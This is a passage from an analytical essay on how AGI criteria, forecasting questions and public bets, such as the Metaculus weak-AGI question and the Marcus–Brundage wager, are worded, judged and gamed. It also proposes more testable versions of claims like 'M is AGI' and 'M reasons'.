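| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | with ordinary judges, yes; with informed ones, unclear |
| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd puzzles | very probably |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | the score, yes; the limit on training data, probably not |
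| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | no confirmed demonstration |

The Loebner Prize was a Turing test contest that no longer takes place. No program ever won its silver medal, which was for a text-only test. Metaculus administrators have interpreted the condition as requiring a test in which reasonably well-informed judges try to expose the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that this makes it the hardest of the four conditions, because nobody works against the system in the others. Jones and Bergen's judges were ordinary people, so GPT-4.5's success with them doesn't settle whether the condition has been met.

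A Winograd puzzle tests whether the solver can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI* reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick thinks GPT-3 met the Winograd condition. That seems generous, since OpenAI reported only 77.7% for GPT-3 on WinoGrande, the set that Metaculus gives as an example. GPT-4 got 87.5% in 2023, and today's models are much stronger.

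GPT-4 also did well enough on SAT mathematics, with 700 points out of 800. But training data drawn from a large part of the web almost certainly includes more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders can't check the number. Read strictly, the ten-exam limit excludes nearly every language model, however good it is at mathematics.

That leaves *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to get through many traps before earning any points. whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argued in 2025 that AI had met the question's conditions in spirit years before, and that only this game kept the question open. Mollick also considers the game the last obstacle. GPT-6 Astra might manage it, because it has finished *Portal*, a puzzle game that looks harder. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes the experiment, which an enthusiast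 ran and which took 3,336 tool calls, at a list price of $571.18. But *Portal* is old and has many published walkthroughs, and developers have little reason to pay for an attempt at an Atari game from 1984.

The question can resolve without a demonstration if developers make a "confident credible statement" that their system meets all four conditions. Brockman's remark that "we're there" doesn't qualify, because it wasn't about these conditions. If people disagree about a system, the question's author and two experts he chooses vote on it.

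In October 2026 the question was still open, and Metaculus gave September 3, 2027 as the median forecast. The middle half of the forecast ran from September 23, 2026 to November 1, 2029. The range could begin in the past because the question resolves to the day when someone first described the system in public, even if the ruling comes later. Forecasters apparently saw about a one in four chance that a qualifying system already existed.

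A much less ambitious question did resolve on Manifold, a betting site that uses play money. *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?* was set to resolve once a single AI had done more than five tasks on the question writer's personal list, and the answer for "before 2026" was yes. The question was easier to settle because one person wrote the list, ran the tests and judged the results, but for the same reason few others would accept the result as evidence of AGI.

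### A stricter question, and a lenient pass mark

The researcher Matthew Barnett wrote a harder question for Metaculus, about the first "general AI system". According to a copy in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the system has to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to unmask it
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari when someone connects it to suitable robot arms
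- average 90% on exam questions from many fields, with at least 75% in every field
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* contains a copy showing that the 75% minimum was gone by March 2026. A system that scores 40% in law can now meet this condition if its other scores are high enough. The rule for combining scores changed after people had already made forecasts.

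Barnett came to think this question was out of date and wrote another, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). It drops the model car and both exams. The conversation must last at least two hours, and the judges and human witnesses must all be experts on how current AI fails. An AI passes if at least half of the judges find it more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses.

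This pass mark is low. Suppose ten judges each talk to five people and one AI, then name the one they think is the AI. If five judges name the AI and the other five each name a different person, the AI passes, even though it got five times as many votes as anyone else. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) used a somewhat stricter version, in which the AI has to beat a third of the human witnesses and competes against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. The group conceded that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become very capable and valuable.

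Forecasters expected AI to pass Barnett's replacement test about four years before it met the "general AI" question that the test replaced. In October 2025, their median date for the new test was May 2029. At about that time, the page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) gave October 2027 for the weak question and June 2033 for "general AI". The "general AI" question also requires a system to assemble a model Ferrari, which probably explains much of the four-year difference, though only 175 people had forecast the new test, compared with about 1,800 for the older question.

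### Ten tasks and a bar of eight

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, published the terms of a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on December 30, 2024. They list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, the bet is fair only if Brundage has a 91% chance of winning.

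A panel that both sides accept will have broad discretion to decide the outcome. The judges should consider what is technically feasible at a modest cost, and Marcus and Brundage suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems don't count.

| Task, shortened | Public evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|
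| Watch a new film, follow the plot and know when to laugh | nothing decisive |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | nothing decisive |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts | Astra's rates of made-up answers in two tests are too far apart to settle this |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | strong results on the simple games of ARC-AGI-3; *Portal* completed |
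| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | the same doubts about made-up answers |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | rapid progress, but no test at this standard |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction | nothing decisive |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | nothing decisive |
| Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof, if mathematicians confirm it |
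| Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Astra helped to formalize that proof; the bet requires 20 successes out of 20 papers |

The panel hasn't ruled on any of these, so the right-hand column is provisional. According to AGI Society, Astra also scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, but that score is weak evidence about whether 10,000 lines of its code would be free of bugs.

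Only seven tasks remain without the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, so AI has to do at least one of those three to reach eight. Most humans will never do any of them. If AI manages only one, it also has to succeed at all seven other tasks. Even if it had an independent 90% chance at each of the seven, it would succeed at all of them only 48% of the time. The bet may well depend on whether a few judges think a novel deserves a Pulitzer.

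In January 2025, long before Astra, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. They had little doubt about some of the individual tasks, giving a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030.

### A test that nobody can prepare for

With both the Metaculus questions and the bet, developers know years in advance what to aim for. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) objects that when testers fix a set of questions in advance, AI teams end up tuning their models to it, at least indirectly.

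In his Turing-AGI test, a judge designs a work experience that lasts several days. The test subject is either an AI or a skilled professional, and gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. The judge might first train the subject as a call-centre operator, then have them take calls while the judge gives feedback. The subject doesn't know beforehand what the job will be. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

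This test combines learning a job and doing it, which other tests separate. It also removes the deception in Turing's game. Ng recalls that in the Loebner competition, imitating human typing errors may have helped programs more than intelligence did.

But Ng doesn't say how many jobs an AI has to do. An AI that answers calls well for three days has shown only that it can answer calls. Matching a skilled human in each of 20 surprise jobs would be much stronger evidence of generality, but testing this would cost 20 times as much. The test would also need a rule for what to do if one judge invents an easy job and another a hard one.

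### How wording moves forecasts

Headlines often leave out the definition behind a forecast. When the median for the weak question stood at January 2026, The Decoder ran the headline *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, although the question covers four tests, one of them an Atari game. The median had been about 2050 in early 2020 and October 2042 a year before the article. January 2026 passed without the question being resolved.

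The research group AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences about two different events. One is when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is the full automation of labour, when machines can do the same for every occupation. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a third definition to AI experts and to superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting other events.

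| What has to happen | Who forecast it, and when | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The four "weakly general AI" conditions | Metaculus users, October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Barnett's "general AI" conditions, including the model car | Metaculus users, October 2026 | November 2030 |
| AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
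| the same | its superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| the same | AI researchers, survey published in September 2026 | 2042 |
| Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

The clearest evidence about wording is the 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116, because AI Impacts put the two questions to randomly chosen parts of the same group. The gap is hard to justify, since an occupation consists of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Perhaps "occupation" made people picture a surgeon or shop assistant instead of a list of duties. The survey had also just asked about individual occupations, which may have reminded them of hard cases.

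But experts and superforecasters gave dates only three years apart when they had the same definition. So in these surveys the wording of the definition affected the dates far more than who answered, though other groups may differ more from each other.

The definitions alone can't explain why the forecasts differ. AI researchers expect AI to do every task, including physical ones, in 2042, while the institute's experts expect it to beat professionals at desk work in 2050, even though that sounds easier. Who was surveyed, or how the question was asked, must matter.

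The 20-year gap between Metaculus's forecast of 2030 and the experts' forecast of 2050 has several causes. The Metaculus conditions are far easier to meet than beating top professionals in every desk job, and the forecasts come from different people in different months. In June 2026, Metaculus still forecast "general AI" for February 2033, so more than two years of the gap appeared over the summer with no change in the definition. To separate the effect of the wording from the effect of who is forecasting, a researcher would have to survey both groups in the same week and randomly assign half of each group to each definition.

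### Two claims rewritten

A deadline alone doesn't make a claim testable. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The prediction doesn't specify which tasks would test those abilities or who would judge the results. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make the prediction more concrete before assessing it.

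The forecasts in Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* are much more exact. One gives a 40% probability that a system will be able to tell whether a chess player has touched one piece and moved another, missing fewer than 1% of blatant cases and giving reasonable justifications in more than 90% of ambiguous ones. Another gives a 90% probability that, by the end of March 2027, AI agents will complete software tasks that take people at least eight hours, with a 50% success rate. In early 2026 the research group METR, which Khoja names as a judge, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Even if that estimate is 20% too high, the true figure is above eight hours, so later evidence has already decided the forecast.

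The same can be done with "model M is AGI" and "model M reasons". The numbers below are only one reasonable choice.

| | Instead of "M is AGI": "M can do professional computer work" | Instead of "M reasons": "M draws correct conclusions from new premises" |
|---|---|---|
| System version | the version on sale on January 4, 2027, unchanged during the test | the same |
| Harness | the developer's own software with its memory and tools; no human help | text only; chain of thought allowed, but no tools or web search |
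| Task population | assignments that clients paid for after that date | problems that people write after that date |
| Sampling | 20 random occupations that people do mainly at a computer, with 50 random assignments from each | 200 problems of each of five kinds, such as seating plans and delivery schedules, in three versions |
| Comparison class | people with at least three years in the occupation, without language models | 600 adults who finished secondary school; each sees only one version of a problem |
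| Threshold | work at least as good as the person's in 25 of the 50 assignments | all three versions right for 80% of problems; an irrelevant clause costs M at most 5 points more accuracy than it costs people |
| Aggregation rule | M reaches the threshold in at least 18 occupations | 80% in every kind of problem; the 5 points apply to all 1,000 problems together |
| Time and cost | no slower and no more expensive than the person | one attempt, 10 minutes and $1 per version |
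| Judge | three specialists per assignment, who don't know whose work is whose | an answer key that two logicians check beforehand |
| Deadline | December 31, 2027 | June 30, 2027 |
| Refuted if | M reaches the threshold in 17 occupations or fewer | M misses either threshold |

If nobody has run the test by the deadline, the claim is undecided, and its supporters can't count that as a success.

To pass the professional-work test reliably, M must be as good as the person more than half the time. If its true rate were 50% in every occupation, it would fall below 25 in many of them by chance, and would pass the whole test only about once in a thousand attempts. At a true rate of 60%, it would pass about 90% of the time. Brockman and Marcus could each predict how many occupations M will pass in, and we would learn more from those predictions than from their views on the word "AGI". Someone who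 thinks AGI must also be able to nurse and cook could accept the result without calling M AGI.

Each problem in the reasoning test has a plain version, a version with an irrelevant clause, and a version with a changed premise that leads to a different answer. A model that recalls the answer to the plain version will get the third version wrong. If errors in the three versions are independent, M needs to get about 93% of each version right to get all three right on 80% of problems. This tests only whether M reaches correct conclusions, so people who care about what happens inside the network need a separate claim about its activations.

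It also matters who judges the claim. Forrester published its definition of "competent AGI" 13 months before it announced that Astra had met it, which protects the firm against the charge of inventing the definition afterwards. But Forrester both wrote the definition and decided that Astra met it.

### How precise criteria fail

Even a precise criterion can become hard to judge if something it refers to no longer exists. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) ended as "Ambiguous". Other criteria become outdated when AI surpasses them, as happened with ARC-AGI-3. But according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, François Chollet had said in advance that a rapid rise in scores would mean real progress towards AGI, so a sceptic who calls the rise meaningless has to disagree with him.

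Wording that looks exact can also prove vague once a system comes close to meeting it. Researchers in an earlier survey forecast when AI would play all Atari games as well as professional game testers, with "no game specific knowledge". Then DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on 57 Atari games. AI Impacts' *Atari early* examines whether this settled the forecast. There are hundreds of Atari games, the testers had only two hours to practise each one, and it's debatable what counts as game-specific knowledge.

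Developers can satisfy the wording of a criterion without satisfying its intent. A company could train one language model on Winograd puzzles, SAT problems and *Montezuma's Revenge* until it did well at all of them. This would meet Metaculus's requirement for a single system, but the model might be no better than before at anything else. Barnett's harder question may have the same problem. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves it won't be one the market's author would call AGI, though so little money was staked that this figure reflects little more than a few people's opinions.

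A precisely worded claim can also stay undecided because nobody runs the test. *Hurtling through 2026* checks a prediction that AI could make a decent visual novel (a game that consists mostly of text and pictures) from a one-paragraph prompt. Sellers advertise such games as almost entirely AI-made, but their makers probably gave the AI far more guidance than one paragraph. The author bets that AI would succeed with a good harness, which is plausible but untested.

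### Remedies and their limits

Testers can keep the tasks secret or write new ones each time. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every question, so the tasks don't stay secret. Writing new tasks costs money. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, estimates that a careful test of whether machines understand what they watch as well as a person seeing it for the first time might cost $25 million to $50 million, more than most universities could afford.

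Using several independent tests makes it harder for a system to pass by a trick. If a system without the ability has a 20% chance of passing each of three tests, it passes all three less than 1% of the time. But this only works if the tests have different weaknesses. If all three use public questions that the system has memorized, adding tests hardly helps.

The people who set a criterion can announce beforehand how they will revise it. For example, they might promise to remove faulty questions and regrade every system, or to name a replacement contest if one closes. Marcus and Brundage had no such rule, but they publicly clarified their mathematics task after the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to it. The task now covers only proofs that build on mathematics already in formal libraries, or within a few pages of it. Forecasters have more reason to complain when a condition is removed while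 their question is still open.

No list of rules covers every unexpected case, so someone needs the authority to interpret the rules. Marcus and Brundage give their panel that authority, much as OpenAI and Microsoft once planned to let experts verify AGI. Judges with more discretion can better protect the intent of a criterion, but their decisions are harder to predict. The judges could reduce this uncertainty by ruling on a dozen invented cases and publishing their answers before the test. Both sides could then see how the judges interpret the rules and raise objections before the test begins.
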